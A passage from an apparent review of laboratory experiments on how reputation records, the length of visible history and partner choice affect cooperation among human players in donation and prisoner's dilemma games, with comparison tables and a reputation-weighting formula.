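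Donors also responded to how they had been treated. With no record and c at $0.75, they gave 39% of the time if they had received a gift at their last turn as recipient, and 12% of the time if they hadn't. And they cared about who would see their choices. In 10 of the 12 sessions, giving was lowest in the final round, when no later donor would see what they did.

Fourteen rounds may be too few to tell whether these effects last. In *Transient nature of cooperation by pay-it-forward reciprocity*, Horita, Takezawa and colleagues (2016) had 131 students in Japan play two games, with up to 45 decisions in each. They arranged groups of 17 or 19 in chains, and each donor could keep 10 yen or give a neighbour 20. In the reputation game, the donor saw one decision the recipient had made towards somebody else. In the pay-it-forward game, the donor saw how another person had just treated him, and nobody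 who might later help him would see his decision.

Donors gave 62% of the time in the reputation game and 42% of the time in the pay-it-forward game. In the reputation game, they gave to 71% of recipients who had given and 47% of those who had not. These rates stayed steady until the end of the chain, where donors learned that nobody was left to judge them. In the pay-it-forward game, how donors had been treated influenced their giving only in the first two rounds. The similar effect in Bolton and colleagues' experiment might therefore have faded if people had played for longer, while the effect of the recipient's record would probably have lasted.

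Again, givers did not fully recover the cost of a gift. Giving cost 10 yen and raised the giver's chance of receiving 20 yen by 24 percentage points, which was worth about 5 yen.

### Kindness or strategy

If donors don't earn back what they give, they may simply be kind, or they may overestimate what a good record is worth. Some evidence on this comes from Horita and colleagues, who used a questionnaire completed a month or two earlier to class participants as selfish or pro-social. Pro-social people were much more likely to give in the pay-it-forward game. The two groups did not differ detectably in the reputation game, so the prospect of being seen apparently led people to give when they would otherwise have kept their money.

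The earliest experiments could not separate the two motives, because donors who saw a recipient's record also had their own to protect. In Wedekind and Milinski (2000), *Cooperation through image scoring in humans*, donors knew how often a recipient had given and refused, and they favoured generous recipients. Russell and colleagues (2020), in *Cooperation through Image Scoring*, repeated the experiment with six groups of ten and got the same central result. In 2001, Ingrid Seinen and Arthur Schram added a comparison without records, and found that many donors considered the recipient's record and many also considered their own. Their participants, who believed the group was twice its real size, met the same people repeatedly in random order. Bolton and colleagues object that some of the helping could therefore have been direct reciprocity.

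In *Indirect Reciprocity and Strategic Reputation Building in an Experimental Helping Game*, Engelmann and Fischbacher (2004) separated helping out of kindness from helping for strategic reasons. They had 80 students in Zurich play 80 rounds in groups of 16, in which a donor could pay 6 points to give the recipient 15. At any time, only half the players had a public score, which showed how many times they had helped in their last five decisions as a donor (m = 5, first-order). The two halves swapped after 40 rounds.

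Donors without a public score could gain nothing by helping, yet they helped more often when the recipient's score was higher. They helped 32% of the time even when neither player had a public score. So some people reward good behaviour, or simply help, when they have nothing to gain. But donors helped more than twice as often when their own score was public. Four in five participants helped clearly more often with a public score than without one, and a quarter of all participants helped only when they had one.

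The most common public score was four out of five, which was also the score with the highest expected payoff in all five sessions. When scores were private, the most common score was zero. Participants had evidently noticed that others tolerate one uncooperative choice in a five-entry record, and many took advantage of this, as Heller and Mohlin's model would predict.

An occasional refusal may also have been a punishment, since a donor who usually helps can refuse a free-rider now and then and still keep a respectable score. Neither Engelmann and Fischbacher nor the participants could tell from the scores which refusals were punishments, because a count of refusals doesn't show who was refused.

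Participants who helped at least twice as often when their score was public earned more, relative to their group, than those whose helping hardly changed. About 15% of participants helped strategically and ignored the recipient's score. If people copied whoever earned most, as in the evolutionary models, such players might become more common until nobody was left to reward a good record.

### When records change nothing

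Kamei, Kobayashi and Tse (2021), in *Observability of Partners' Past Play and Cooperation*, gave participants a longer record and found no benefit. In their experiment, 192 students at Osaka University played a prisoner's dilemma with g = 1/3 and l = 2/3 in groups of four. The computer randomly re-paired the members of each group every round. Each game had a 14 in 15 chance of continuing after each round, so it lasted about 15 rounds on average. Participants then joined new groups and started again with blank records. They played for at least an hour.

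| What players saw | Cooperation, first round | Cooperation, all rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.6% | 52.1% |
| The partner's last five actions | 72.9% | 50.7% |
| Both sides' actions in the partner's last five encounters | 63.6% | 58.5% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Each condition had only 64 participants in four sessions, so a modest benefit from second-order information remains possible.

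Kamei and colleagues chose their payoffs and continuation probability to meet Takahashi's conditions for cooperation with records. But cooperation was also an equilibrium without records, because contagion works quickly in a group of four. The researchers note that theory therefore gave no reason to expect the records to help.

Kamei and colleagues also estimated which strategies best fitted the participants' choices. The share who always defected was about 22% without records, 16% with the partner's actions and 17% with both sides' actions. They attribute the disappointing result to these players, citing Sugaya and Wolitzky's proof about large anonymous groups. Permanent defectors may explain why cooperation stayed near one half in all three conditions, but not why records failed to raise it, since these players were at least as common without records.

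A better explanation may be that the records replaced a rule that already sustained cooperation. Without records, an estimated 61% of participants played tit-for-tat, which among changing partners means copying the last partner's action. With records, tit-for-tat was much less common. An estimated 36% of participants responded to their current partner's past actions in the first-order condition, and 58% responded to some part of the record in the second-order condition. Cooperation hardly changed, so the new rules were apparently little better than tit-for-tat at sustaining it in a group of four.

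Records should be more useful in larger groups. Duffy and Ochs (2008), in *Cooperative Behavior and the Frequency of Social Interaction*, ran most of their sessions at the University of Pittsburgh with groups of 14. In their prisoner's dilemma, g and l were both 1, and each game had a 90% chance of continuing after every round. When the computer drew new pairs each round and showed players nothing about their new partners, 43% cooperated in the first round, but cooperation averaged 7.5% over a whole session.

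Average cooperation rose to 17.3% when players saw their partner's last action, and to 17.6% when they saw the average payoff in the partner's last encounter. From that payoff, a player could tell whether somebody had defected, but not always who. Duffy and Ochs found only the second increase statistically significant. They ran just three sessions in which players saw the last action, and cooperation in those ranged from 9% to 28%. When pairs stayed together for a whole game, cooperation averaged 55%, and it rose with experience to 63% in the second half of the sessions.

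Many people in the large groups would have cooperated if they had expected others to. In three more sessions, Duffy and Ochs asked 42 participants how many of the other 13 would have to cooperate before they would do so themselves in a single game. Fourteen said they never would, and the other 28 gave numbers with a median of eight. Everyone then played the repeated game without records and predicted before each round how many others would cooperate. Average cooperation was 4%, and the 28 conditional cooperators mostly acted in line with their stated thresholds and their predictions of little cooperation. Showing Alice one past action by Bob does little about this problem, because she still doesn't know whether enough other people will start cooperating.

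Showing players their group's past actions does not necessarily raise cooperation if they can't tell who took them. In *Cooperation Among Strangers Under the Shadow of the Future*, Camera and Casari (2009) studied groups of four at Purdue University, with g and l both 1/3 and a 95% chance of continuing. Players cooperated 59.5% of the time without records and 58.6% when they saw every past action in the group but not who had taken it. When they saw each person's full history under a fixed identity number, they cooperated 81.5% of the time.

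The anonymous list showed how cooperative the group had been, but players could not use it to single anybody out. Identity numbers let them do this and recognise anyone who had cheated them before. The average game was long enough for each pair in a group of four to meet six or seven times. Players mostly punished people who had defected on them personally, so much of the gain probably came from direct reciprocity.

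### Why the results differ

Without records, Camera and Casari's participants cooperated 52 percentage points more than Duffy and Ochs's. Camera and Casari's game rewarded cooperation better, lasted longer and had smaller groups. To test the effect of group size, they ran four more sessions of the same game in groups of 14. Cooperation fell to 23.6%, so group size seems to account for about 36 of the 52 points. The estimate is rough, because the large groups played only one game, while the small ones played five and became more cooperative with practice. Small groups are also not enough to produce high cooperation, since Duffy and Ochs's groups of six cooperated only 15% of the time without records, not reliably more than their groups of 14.

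The next table compares the studies that tested anonymous records. For the one-sided games, g is c/(b − c), as in the donation game.

| Study | g | Whom players met | Length | Record | Cooperation without it | Cooperation with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bolton and colleagues, low cost | 0.25 | Nobody twice | 14 rounds | Last action | 75% | about 65% |
| Bolton and colleagues, high cost | 1.5 | Nobody twice | 14 rounds | Last action | 19% | about 35% |
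| Horita and colleagues | 1 | Groups of 17 or 19 | Up to 45 decisions | One past action | 42% | 62% |
| Duffy and Ochs | 1 | Groups of 14 | 10 rounds on average | Last action | 7.5% | 17.3% |
| Kamei and colleagues | 0.33 | Groups of four | 15 rounds on average | Last five actions | 52.1% | 50.7% |
| Camera and Casari | 0.33 | Groups of four | 20 rounds on average | All the group's actions, unattributed | 59.5% | 58.6% |

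First-order records were associated with more cooperation when the cooperation rate without them was below one half, but not when it was above one half. Without records, cooperation was low when the temptation to defect was large. When the temptation was small, either the low cost of helping or the likelihood of meeting the same people again may already have kept people cooperating, which would leave less room for records to increase cooperation.

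Kamei and Nesterov (2020), in *Endogenous Monitoring through Gossiping in an Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, used Camera and Casari's payoffs and continuation probability with 360 participants at the University of York. Participants were in groups of eight and could meet any of the other seven members in each round. Without records, cooperation soon collapsed even though g was only 1/3. In the other conditions, players could report what their partner had just done, and the software ensured that reports were true. When reporting was free, most players reported and cooperation was high. The need for records therefore seems to depend on group size as well as on g.

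Kamei and Nesterov also came closest to testing the effect of the history's length. In some groups, only a player's next partner saw a report about that player, so m was at most 1. In others, every later partner saw all the reports about that player. When reports were free, the short record worked as well as the long one.

When each report cost one point, compared with the 25 points each player earned from mutual cooperation, people reported only occasionally, so the short record was usually blank and had almost no effect. In the groups with the long record, reports accumulated until they were informative, and cooperation rose. The longer history helped because it made up for missing entries. In Kamei and colleagues' later study, the software recorded every action, so there were no missing entries for a five-entry history to make up for. That study's results also raise the possibility that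 the gain seen here may have come from letting people choose to report rather than from the information itself.

Players' experience could matter too. In an experiment published in 2000, Steven Schwartz, Richard Young and Kristina Zvinakis varied how much players saw of a partner's past. This had a large effect at first, but average cooperation fell from 25% in the first two games to 11% in the fifth to seventh. Bolton and colleagues' participants played a single game and made only seven decisions each as donors, so their response to records might have weakened with more practice. Horita and colleagues' steady results over 45 decisions count against this.

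The content of the record could be another reason for the split. Context clearly helped in Bolton and colleagues' game but had at most a small effect in Kamei and colleagues'. Context may help more if somebody else interprets it for the players. In a 2013 experiment described by Kamei and colleagues, Dale Stahl labelled each player green (good) or purple (bad) using a rule much like standing. The labels raised cooperation, perhaps because players didn't have to work out whether a past defection was justified.

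These explanations come from comparing a few studies that differ in several ways at once. None of the researchers varied the temptation, the group size and the record in the same experiment, and none compared, say, one, three and five past actions with everything else held constant.

### No way to leave

In nearly all these experiments, players who disliked a partner's record could respond only by defecting or withholding help, which damages their own record if it is first-order (showing what they did but not their partner's record). A weak response to such records could therefore mean that a single past action tells players too little about a partner, or that they know enough but are reluctant to act on it.

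Assigning partners also protects people with bad records. In Bolton and colleagues' low-cost sessions, recipients who had last kept their money still received a gift 58% of the time from donors who saw only that action. Each donor could only help the assigned recipient or keep the money. A donor choosing between that recipient and one who had last given could have passed over the first without appearing mean. A bad last action might then have cost the recipient up to the full $1.25 instead of 13 cents.

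Camera and Casari also tested a version without records in which players could pay 5 points after each encounter to take 10 points from their partner. In theory this option should make no difference, since a selfish player would never pay for it. But cooperators used it against 58% of the defectors they met, and overall cooperation rose from 59.5% to 74.2%. Of the cooperators who fined a defector, 75.5% cooperated again in the next round, compared with 46.7% of those who did not. People who impose fines may be more committed cooperators to begin with. Still, it looks as though some players in the basic game defect on innocent partners because they have no other way to retaliate. Both players lost points with each fine, so players achieved only 65% of the possible gains from cooperation, compared with 59.5% without fines and 81.5% with full histories and identity numbers.

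Schwartz, Young and Zvinakis let participants stay out of a round and receive 60 points, the same as each player got from mutual defection. Staying out protected them from being exploited, but they could not use the round to look for a better partner.

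## Experiments in which players choose their partners

Some researchers have let participants look for better partners, often in a dynamic network. Each player plays only with the people they are linked to, and can cut links and form new ones between rounds.

Cuesta, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues (2015), in *Reputation drives cooperative behaviour and network formation in human groups*, varied how many past rounds players could see while keeping the game the same, so their experiment is the most useful one here on how long a history needs to be.

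### Windows of zero, one, three and five actions

Cuesta and colleagues had 243 students in Madrid play in groups of 17 to 25. Each player started with links to four others. In every round, each player made a single choice to cooperate or defect with everyone she was linked to. For each neighbour who cooperated, she earned 7 points if she cooperated too and 10 if she defected. She earned nothing from a neighbour who defected, whatever she chose. These payoffs give g = 3/7 and l = 0.

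Players could then cut any links and propose up to five new ones, and each recipient could accept or reject the proposal. Players saw the last m actions of everybody in the group (first-order information). At m = 0 they saw only how many of their neighbours had cooperated. Each game lasted 25 rounds, though the players did not know this.

| | m = 0 | m = 1 | m = 3 | m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation, all rounds | 23.9% | 49.2% | 57.6% | 58.8% |
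| Share of possible links in place at the end | 84.8% | 61.0% | 61.3% | 61.1% |
| Links proposed, per player and round | 3.64 | 3.85 | 3.21 | 2.99 |
| Links accepted, per player and round | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Links broken, per player and round | 1.15 | 1.61 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Average lifetime of a link, in rounds | 2.75 | 2.18 | 3.21 | 3.23 |

Without a record, cooperation fell from about 50% to about 20% over the game. It stayed near 50% at m = 1 and near 60% at m = 3 and m = 5, and the last two were statistically indistinguishable.

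The networks were densest at m = 0, where people cooperated least. In a group of 25, the average player would have ended with about 20 partners at m = 0 and about 15 in the other conditions. But only about four of the 20 would have been cooperating, compared with eight or nine of the 15 at m = 3.

A link to a defector does no harm in this game, so a player who cares only about her own points should accept everybody. Players came close to doing this at m = 0. When they could see records, they favoured cooperators and cut links with defectors, although this gained them nothing directly.

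Suppose a player who defects once loses a share x of her cooperating neighbours for r rounds. She gains 3 points from each cooperating neighbour in the round when she defects, then loses 7 points per round for each one who has left. Defecting leaves her no better off if x × r is at least 3/7, however many cooperating neighbours she had. For example, if a fifth of them leave, they must stay away for at least three rounds to cancel her gain.

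Cutting a link, like refusing a partner, avoids the punisher's problem. In Heller and Mohlin's model, first-order records could not support full cooperation in this game if partners were assigned, because g is greater than l. The players in Madrid did not reach full cooperation either, but they sustained a moderate level of cooperation for 25 rounds.

### How much the comparison shows

Players at m = 0 could not tell which of their neighbours had defected, so they could cut links but didn't know which ones to cut. The rise from 24% to 49% between m = 0 and m = 1 therefore combines the effect of giving players information about strangers with the effect of showing them which of their own partners had defected.

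The comparison between m = 1 and m = 3 has a different weakness. Five groups played with m = 0 and m = 1 in June 2013, and six other groups played with m = 3 and m = 5 that autumn. The gain of about eight percentage points from a longer window may therefore partly reflect differences between the groups. Cuesta and colleagues report very small margins of error, but these match a calculation that treats all 2,850 choices at m = 1 as independent. The choices came from only five groups, whose members reacted to each other for 25 rounds, so the true uncertainty is larger.

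The most reliable comparison is between m = 3 and m = 5, because the same people played both and half the groups started with each. Cooperation differed by about one point. If showing more than one action increases cooperation, showing three appears to be enough to get the full benefit.

The figures on links also need care, because the reported number of broken links is higher than the number of accepted ones in every condition, although the networks grew. Cuesta and colleagues must have counted the two differently, so only comparisons between conditions are safe. They also write in one place that longer records led to more broken links, but their averages show about half as many at m = 3 and m = 5 as at m = 1. There were 22% fewer proposals and 25% fewer acceptances at m = 5 than at m = 1, so each proposal was almost as likely to be accepted.

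Links seem to have lasted about a round longer with the longer windows than with m = 1, but lifetimes varied so much that Cuesta and colleagues could not confirm the difference statistically. The averages also leave out links that still existed when the game ended, which would include the most durable partnerships.

Most players did not try to keep a perfect record. With m = 3, they usually had two cooperative actions on record, and with m = 5, between two and four. Hardly anyone cooperated more than ten times in a row. Since others paid particular attention to the latest action, players who defected even occasionally lost some links. Engelmann and Fischbacher's participants had also settled for slightly imperfect records, though their partners could only refuse to help them.

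### Partner choice without reputation

Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011) had already found, in *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, that cooperation stayed high if players could change their links often. Players tended to break links with defectors and form them with cooperators. Cooperation was also high in *Cooperation Survives and Cheating Pays in a Dynamic Network Structure* (Antonioni, Sánchez and Tomassini, 2016), where about 60% cooperated throughout and players knew the other person's last action when deciding about a link.

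In an experiment published in 2012, Wang, Suri and Watts showed players everybody's last five actions. Antonioni and colleagues report that more than 80% cooperated at first, at almost all the rates at which players could change links, and that cooperation declined towards the end, which players knew was coming.

Cuesta and colleagues objected that players in all these experiments knew something about what others had done, so this information, rather than the freedom to change partners, might have sustained cooperation. They took the collapse of cooperation at m = 0 as evidence that changing partners does not help unless players know each other's reputations.

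In *Cooperation, clustering, and assortative mixing in dynamic networks*, Melamed, Harrell and Simpson (2018) reported a much larger experiment, with 2,675 participants, and reached the opposite conclusion. In each of 16 rounds, players could pay 50 units to give a partner 100, which makes g and l both 1. Some players saw the reputation of anyone they might link to, some saw a more limited version, and some saw nothing about new candidates. When players could change links every round, almost everyone was soon cooperating in all three conditions. Melamed and colleagues concluded that records help people choose partners but that "cooperation levels are driven purely by dynamics".

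Cuesta and colleagues replied in *Reputation is required for cooperation to emerge in dynamic networks* (2018) that even the players without reputational information saw each current partner's last action, both when deciding whether to cooperate and when deciding whom to drop. A defector could therefore expect to lose partners, who had reason to replace him with a stranger they knew nothing about. The reply concludes that Melamed and colleagues had no condition truly without reputation.

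The reply correctly describes what players saw, but it uses "reputation" both for how Bob treated Alice and for how he treated others. These are the same if Bob must choose one action for all his partners, and Alice's own experience then gives her a record with m = 1. If he can treat each partner differently, her experience shows only how he treated her.

In *The effects of reputation on inequality in network cooperation games*, Tsvetkova (2021) reanalyses data from Melamed and colleagues, who ran the game both with and without information about how partners had treated other people. With frequent changes of partner, more than 95% of choices were cooperative in both versions. Players needed to know who had cheated them, but apparently not how their partners had treated others. Players at m = 0 in Madrid could not tell who had cheated them. Graser and colleagues' simulated players also cooperated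 more when they could leave a partner who had treated them badly, even though new partners arrived without records.

Experience with current partners is not always enough, however. In 2015 Edoardo Gallo and Chang Yan published an online experiment with 364 people, in which some players saw the last five actions of their direct neighbours and others saw those of everyone. Antonioni and colleagues put cooperation at about 30% in the first case and 50–60% in the second. PsyPost's *Cooperative communities emerge in transparent social networks* (2015) describes the rate as almost doubling. The 2018 reply cites this experiment to support the view that cooperation differs little between reputation conditions, which seems inconsistent with both accounts.

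The table compares what players knew about their present partners and about people they might link to.

| Experiment | Current partners | Candidates | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuesta and colleagues, m = 0 | Nothing about individuals | Nothing | Fell to about 20% |
| Gallo and Yan, neighbours only | Last five actions | Nothing | About 30% |
| Melamed and colleagues, no reputation | Last action | Nothing | Almost 100% |
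| Cuesta and colleagues, m = 1 | Last action | Last action | About 50% |
| Rand and colleagues, frequent changes | Last action | Last action | About 60% |
| Cuesta and colleagues, m = 5 | Last five actions | Last five actions | About 60% |
| Gallo and Yan, everyone | Last five actions | Last five actions | 50–60% |
| Wang, Suri and Watts | Last five actions | Last five actions | Above 80% at first |

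Cooperation varied more between experiments with similar information than between Cuesta and colleagues' windows of one and five. The second and third rows differ by about 70 points, although players in both knew only about their current partners. The length of the window cannot explain this difference, since the players with the longer window cooperated less. Records of strangers raised cooperation in Gallo and Yan's experiment, where it was low without them. They could hardly have raised it in Melamed and colleagues' experiment, where players already cooperated almost all the time. First-order records had shown a similar pattern in experiments with assigned partners.

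Differences in payoffs probably explain some of the variation. Cuesta and colleagues suggest that their players in Madrid cooperated less than those of Wang, Suri and Watts because l was zero in the Madrid experiment. When l is positive, cooperators lose points by staying linked to a defector, so they have a stronger reason to cut the link.

### Refusing a partner and finding a better one

In a network experiment, players can leave a partner, approach somebody else and reject an approach. *Play it Again* (Kamei and Putterman, 2013) describes an experiment in which Arno Riedl and Aljaž Ule separated some of these freedoms. Participants played 60 prisoner's dilemmas with changing, anonymous partners and saw only a partner's most recent action, so m was 1 throughout.

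Some participants had to play with an assigned partner. Others could refuse their assigned partner but not look for another. A third group saw two candidates in each round and said which were acceptable. Cooperation rose to more than 50% in the third group but declined in the other two, where it averaged around 10%.

Players saw only one past action in both cases, so this comparison bears directly on partner choice. They sustained a moderate amount of cooperation when they could compare two people, but being able to refuse a single person made little difference. With a second candidate available, players gave up less by refusing a defector, and defectors risked losing their place to someone with a better record.

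Hauk and Nagel found in 2001 that letting players opt out could even reduce cooperation. In one version of their ten-round games, either partner could cancel a round, and both then received more than they would have earned from mutual defection. Kamei and Putterman report that participants cooperated less in this version than when nobody could opt out. Again, opting out didn't let them find another partner.

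Corten, Rosenkranz and colleagues (2016), in *Reputation Effects in Social Networks Do Not Promote Cooperation*, tested the effect of records without partner choice. They placed 156 participants in groups of six for 40 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma in which g and l were both 1. The computer matched each person with two others per round. Players in half of the groups saw only the results of their own encounters, while the rest saw the results of everyone's and so had complete histories with second-order information.

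Seeing everybody's encounters made no detectable difference to cooperation. With this extra information, cooperation was slightly lower at one university and slightly higher at another, but neither difference was statistically significant. When the data were combined, cooperation was almost equal in the two conditions.

The lack of partner choice may be one reason. Corten and colleagues note that participants could not avoid uncooperative people. But each pair met about 16 times on average, so players could also punish and reward one another based on their own experience. In the theory they tested, cooperation requires d to be at least 1/2 when everyone sees every encounter and at least 5/7 when people see only their own. In a 40-round game, many players may have cared enough about the future to meet both conditions. The same problem applies to Kamei, Kobayashi and Tse's experiment, which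 used groups of four.

A stronger test would vary both the record of past behaviour and the freedom to choose partners in the same experiment. Only one of the nine experiments Tsvetkova reanalysed did this.

### When both sides must agree

Freedom to choose partners does not always help cooperators, because cheats want good partners too. In some experiments, people may join any group they like, so low contributors can follow high contributors from group to group. Kamei and Putterman conclude from a review of such experiments that partner choice works better when people have to earn their partners by their past behaviour.

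In a 2005 experiment by Talbot Page, Louis Putterman and Bulent Unel, participants saw each other's average past contributions every three rounds and ranked the people they wanted in their next group of four. A computer formed groups from those who ranked one another highly. High contributors ended up together and kept contributing.

In groups made up of the highest contributors, half the members still gave everything in what they knew was the last round, when they had nothing further to gain. In a version without partner choice, almost 88% gave nothing in the last round. So partner choice probably brought together people who wanted to cooperate, as well as giving selfish people a reason to act as if they did.

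Two experiments at the University of Bergen used direct consent instead of rankings. Strømland, Tjøtta and Torsvik (2018), in *Mutual choice of partner and communication in a repeated prisoner's dilemma*, found that choosing partners by mutual consent strongly increased cooperation and let participants form long partnerships in which each rewarded the other. When participants could also use a common chat room, their promises helped them find and keep partners.

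Serdarevic, Strømland and Tjøtta (2021), in *It pays to be nice*, asked who benefits from choosing partners. They first classified participants by how much each would contribute in a single game in response to each possible contribution by a partner. Participants then played 20 rounds in groups of five or nine, so one person in each round had no partner and earned nothing. Under partner choice, participants entered the number of the person they wanted, and two people who named each other became a pair. The others were paired at random.

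Participants knew only what had happened in their own partnerships and could not take notes. Even so, mutual choices rose from 5.4% of matches in the first round to 71.7% in the last. In all three versions of the experiment, people classified as cooperators earned more when they could choose partners than when the computer matched them. Free riders earned less, but the estimates for them are rough because only 5–12% of participants were free riders.

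The Bergen researchers also varied how much participants saw of their own history. In groups of nine, some saw a list of all their previous partners and earnings, while others saw only the current round. On a scale from 0 to 100, partner choice raised earnings by 10.2 points with the full list and by 19.0 points without it. Serdarevic and colleagues suggest that people who remember less about the alternatives may try harder to keep a partner.

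Most of that gap, however, comes from the groups without partner choice, which earned 59.5 with the full list and 53.3 without it. Groups with partner choice earned 69.7 with the list and 72.3 without it. The two versions also took place two years apart, and the difference in the effect of choice is only weakly significant. These results give little reason to think that a shorter memory improves partner choice, though it did not noticeably harm it.

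### Partial records and fresh starts

Kamei and Putterman varied how much players could see of a candidate's past, but used a random selection of past choices rather than a window. In their experiment, 250 Brown University students played in sets of ten. Each student played four games of ten rounds and began each game with a blank record. In every round, players ranked five candidates, and a computer paired those who ranked each other highly.

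Each partner had 10 points and could put any number into a joint account. In the version with high gains, each point in the account paid 0.85 points to both partners, so contributing a point cost the contributor 0.15 and gave the partner 0.85. If the contribution affects only the next match, the contributor recovers the 0.15 points if the next partner contributes at least 0.15/0.85, or about 0.18, points more as a result. In the version with low gains, the account paid 0.65 to each, and the required increase was about 0.54. These thresholds equal c/b, the ratio that also determined how patient players had to be in the simple donation game.

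Some players saw each candidate's average contribution over all earlier rounds of the current game. Others saw an average that left out about half of those rounds at random, and a third group had only their own memory to go on. Contributions were generally highest with the full average and lowest without a record. The effect of the incomplete average was usually closer to that of the full average than to that of no record, even though it covered only four or five contributions by the final round of a game.

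An average can conceal recent cheating. A player who gives 10 points in each of three rounds and nothing in the fourth still shows an average of 7.5. Potential partners who saw only the last round would see the zero. Kamei and Putterman note that such a player might still attract a fairly cooperative partner if contributions vary enough within the group. A long average therefore gives people with good records some room to cheat and makes it harder for people with bad records to recover.

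Participants began each new game with a blank record and could use what they had learned in earlier games. First-round contributions tended to rise from one game to the next whenever players could see records. Participants also learned that others would stop contributing near the end of a game, and in some conditions they began to stop earlier too. When gains were high and information was good, cooperation still grew over the four games.

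### What players could learn from a score

Antonioni and colleagues' 2016 experiment used the same payoffs as the one in Madrid but replaced the sequence of five actions with a count of the cooperative ones. In the version with accurate counts, cooperation began at about 60% and ended at about 50%. Antonioni and colleagues think that hiding the order may have made players more cautious, because they could no longer identify the latest action. Players also couldn't recognise a neighbour from one round to the next, so they could judge neighbours only by the count.

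In *Know Thy Neighbor*, Antonioni, Cacault and colleagues (2014) made players pay to see a potential partner's last action. According to the 2016 article, final cooperation was between 40% and 60% at the two prices tested, compared with 80–90% when the information was free. Awaya's theory had shown that even a tiny cost of looking could undermine cooperation with assigned partners, but in this experiment a cost only reduced it. Players who can choose their partners have more use for a record, because it can help them find a better partner.

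When information was free, cooperation was 80–90% even though players saw only one past action. This is well above the level in Cuesta and colleagues' experiment, where players saw five.

In *Reputations for treatment of outgroup members*, Simpson, Montgomery and Melamed (2023) varied which actions counted towards a player's score. The score always showed the average amount the player had given over the previous three rounds. The 1,073 American participants could give each partner up to 50 units per round, which the researchers doubled. Every four rounds, players could cut one link and propose another.

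In one condition, players did not know each other's political party. In the others they did, and the score covered gifts to everyone, gifts only to the player's own party, or gifts to each party separately. In the first eight rounds, players favoured their own party by about 5 units per gift when scores covered only that party, by about 2.6 units when they covered everyone, and by about 1.4 units when they covered each party separately. These figures follow from Simpson and colleagues' estimates before they adjusted for how each partner had behaved.

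With a three-round history, cooperation was high in all four conditions by the end. But the early differences affected who stayed connected, and the contents of the history influenced whom people cooperated with. Networks divided less along party lines when players had separate scores.

### Who gains, and what happens when records are false

Records can raise total earnings and still leave some people worse off. To study this, Tsvetkova measured how unequally points were distributed and how closely players' totals corresponded to how often they had cooperated.

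Records of past behaviour reduced inequality in seven of eight comparisons when experimenters matched players at random. They had no consistent effect when players chose their partners, increasing inequality in ten of 23 comparisons. Only Cuesta and colleagues' experiment showed a clear increase. Tsvetkova attributes it to the unusual m = 0 condition, in which players could not identify defectors and lost no points by dealing with them, so they excluded nobody.

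Records more often helped cooperators relative to defectors. They did so in 12 of the 15 comparisons with partner choice that remained after Tsvetkova set aside eight in which almost everyone cooperated. Several of these comparisons share a control group, so together they provide less evidence than 15 independent comparisons would.

Cooperators can lose this advantage if records are false. In the second version of Antonioni and colleagues' experiment, players could spend 4 points to raise their visible score by one point for a single round. The score still ran from zero to five, and nobody could tell whether a score was genuine. Groups of 20 played for 30 rounds.

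Overall cooperation hardly changed when players could buy false scores. About 60% of players were honest, meaning that they seldom or never bought a better score. The rest bought them regularly and cooperated less. These buyers usually aimed for a visible score of about three, which was typical of honest players and was enough to keep most of their links. Even after paying for their false scores, they earned more than the honest players and about as much as people did when all scores were genuine. The honest players therefore earned less than they would have with genuine scores. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.37 with false scores and 0.27 without.

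Always defecting and buying a score of three is better than earning that score for a player with at least seven cooperating neighbours. Buying it costs 12 points per round, while really cooperating in three rounds out of five means giving up an average of 1.8 points per round for each cooperating neighbour. In a trial session, Antonioni and colleagues had charged 9 points instead of 4. At that price a player would have needed more than 15 cooperating neighbours, out of a possible 19, for buying to be worthwhile, and very few people bought a better score.

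## How people read a short history

The players in Madrid who saw everyone's last few actions still had to decide how to judge a person by them. Three actions can form eight different sequences, and five can form 32. Cuesta and colleagues examined which sequences got a player's link proposals accepted. They found that two players were about equally likely to be accepted if they had cooperated equally often and their most recent actions were the same. The order of their earlier actions made no detectable difference, so the 32 sequences can be grouped into ten combinations of how often a player cooperated and what they did last.

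### The last action counts double

Cuesta and colleagues summarise this in a formula:

reputation = w × last action + (1 − w) × share of cooperative actions.

The last action is scored 1 for cooperation and 0 for defection, and it also counts towards the share of rounds in which the player cooperated. Suppose w is one half, so that the last action and the share have equal weight. Bob cooperated twice and then defected, while Carol defected and then cooperated twice. Both have a share of two thirds, but Bob's reputation is 0.33 and Carol's is 0.83.

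The values of w that best fitted the accepted proposals were lower, at 0.280 for m = 3 and, as in Xia and colleagues' simulations, 0.165 for m = 5. With the first of these, Bob scores 0.48 and Carol 0.76. (The methods section of the article attaches w to the share instead, but only the formula above agrees with the results.)

Players judged others roughly as if they were counting cooperative actions and counting the latest one double, whether they saw three actions or five. The last action enters the formula twice. At m = 3 it contributes up to 0.52 to a player's reputation, compared with 0.24 for each earlier action. At m = 5 the figures are 0.33 and 0.17.

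A longer window therefore reduces the penalty for a single defection. The table shows the reputation of a player who defects once and otherwise always cooperates. With m = 1, reputation is the player's last action.

| Rounds since the defection | m = 1 | m = 3 | m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.83 |
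| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The total loss is the same in each column. At m = 1 the player loses 1 in a single round, while at m = 5 he loses 0.33 and then 0.17 in each of four more rounds. An impatient player would mind the loss at m = 5 less. With either of the longer windows, one cooperative action restores about half of what he lost.

When the window is longer, players react more mildly to each defection they see, which cancels the longer window's extra deterrence. This may help to explain why the players in Madrid cooperated no more at m = 5 than at m = 3. The explanation assumes that a player who loses a given amount of reputation loses the same number of links whatever the length of the window.

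The formula is based only on decisions to accept a proposal. In their 2018 reply, Cuesta and colleagues write that players also used reputation when they cut links and proposed new ones. In the original article, they suggest that online markets should show a seller's last transaction beside the usual percentage of successful transactions. Their experiment did not test this, since players with a window of three or five always saw the whole sequence. Players in the study by Antonioni and colleagues saw only a count of cooperative actions and cooperated almost as much.

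### What a partner has just done to you

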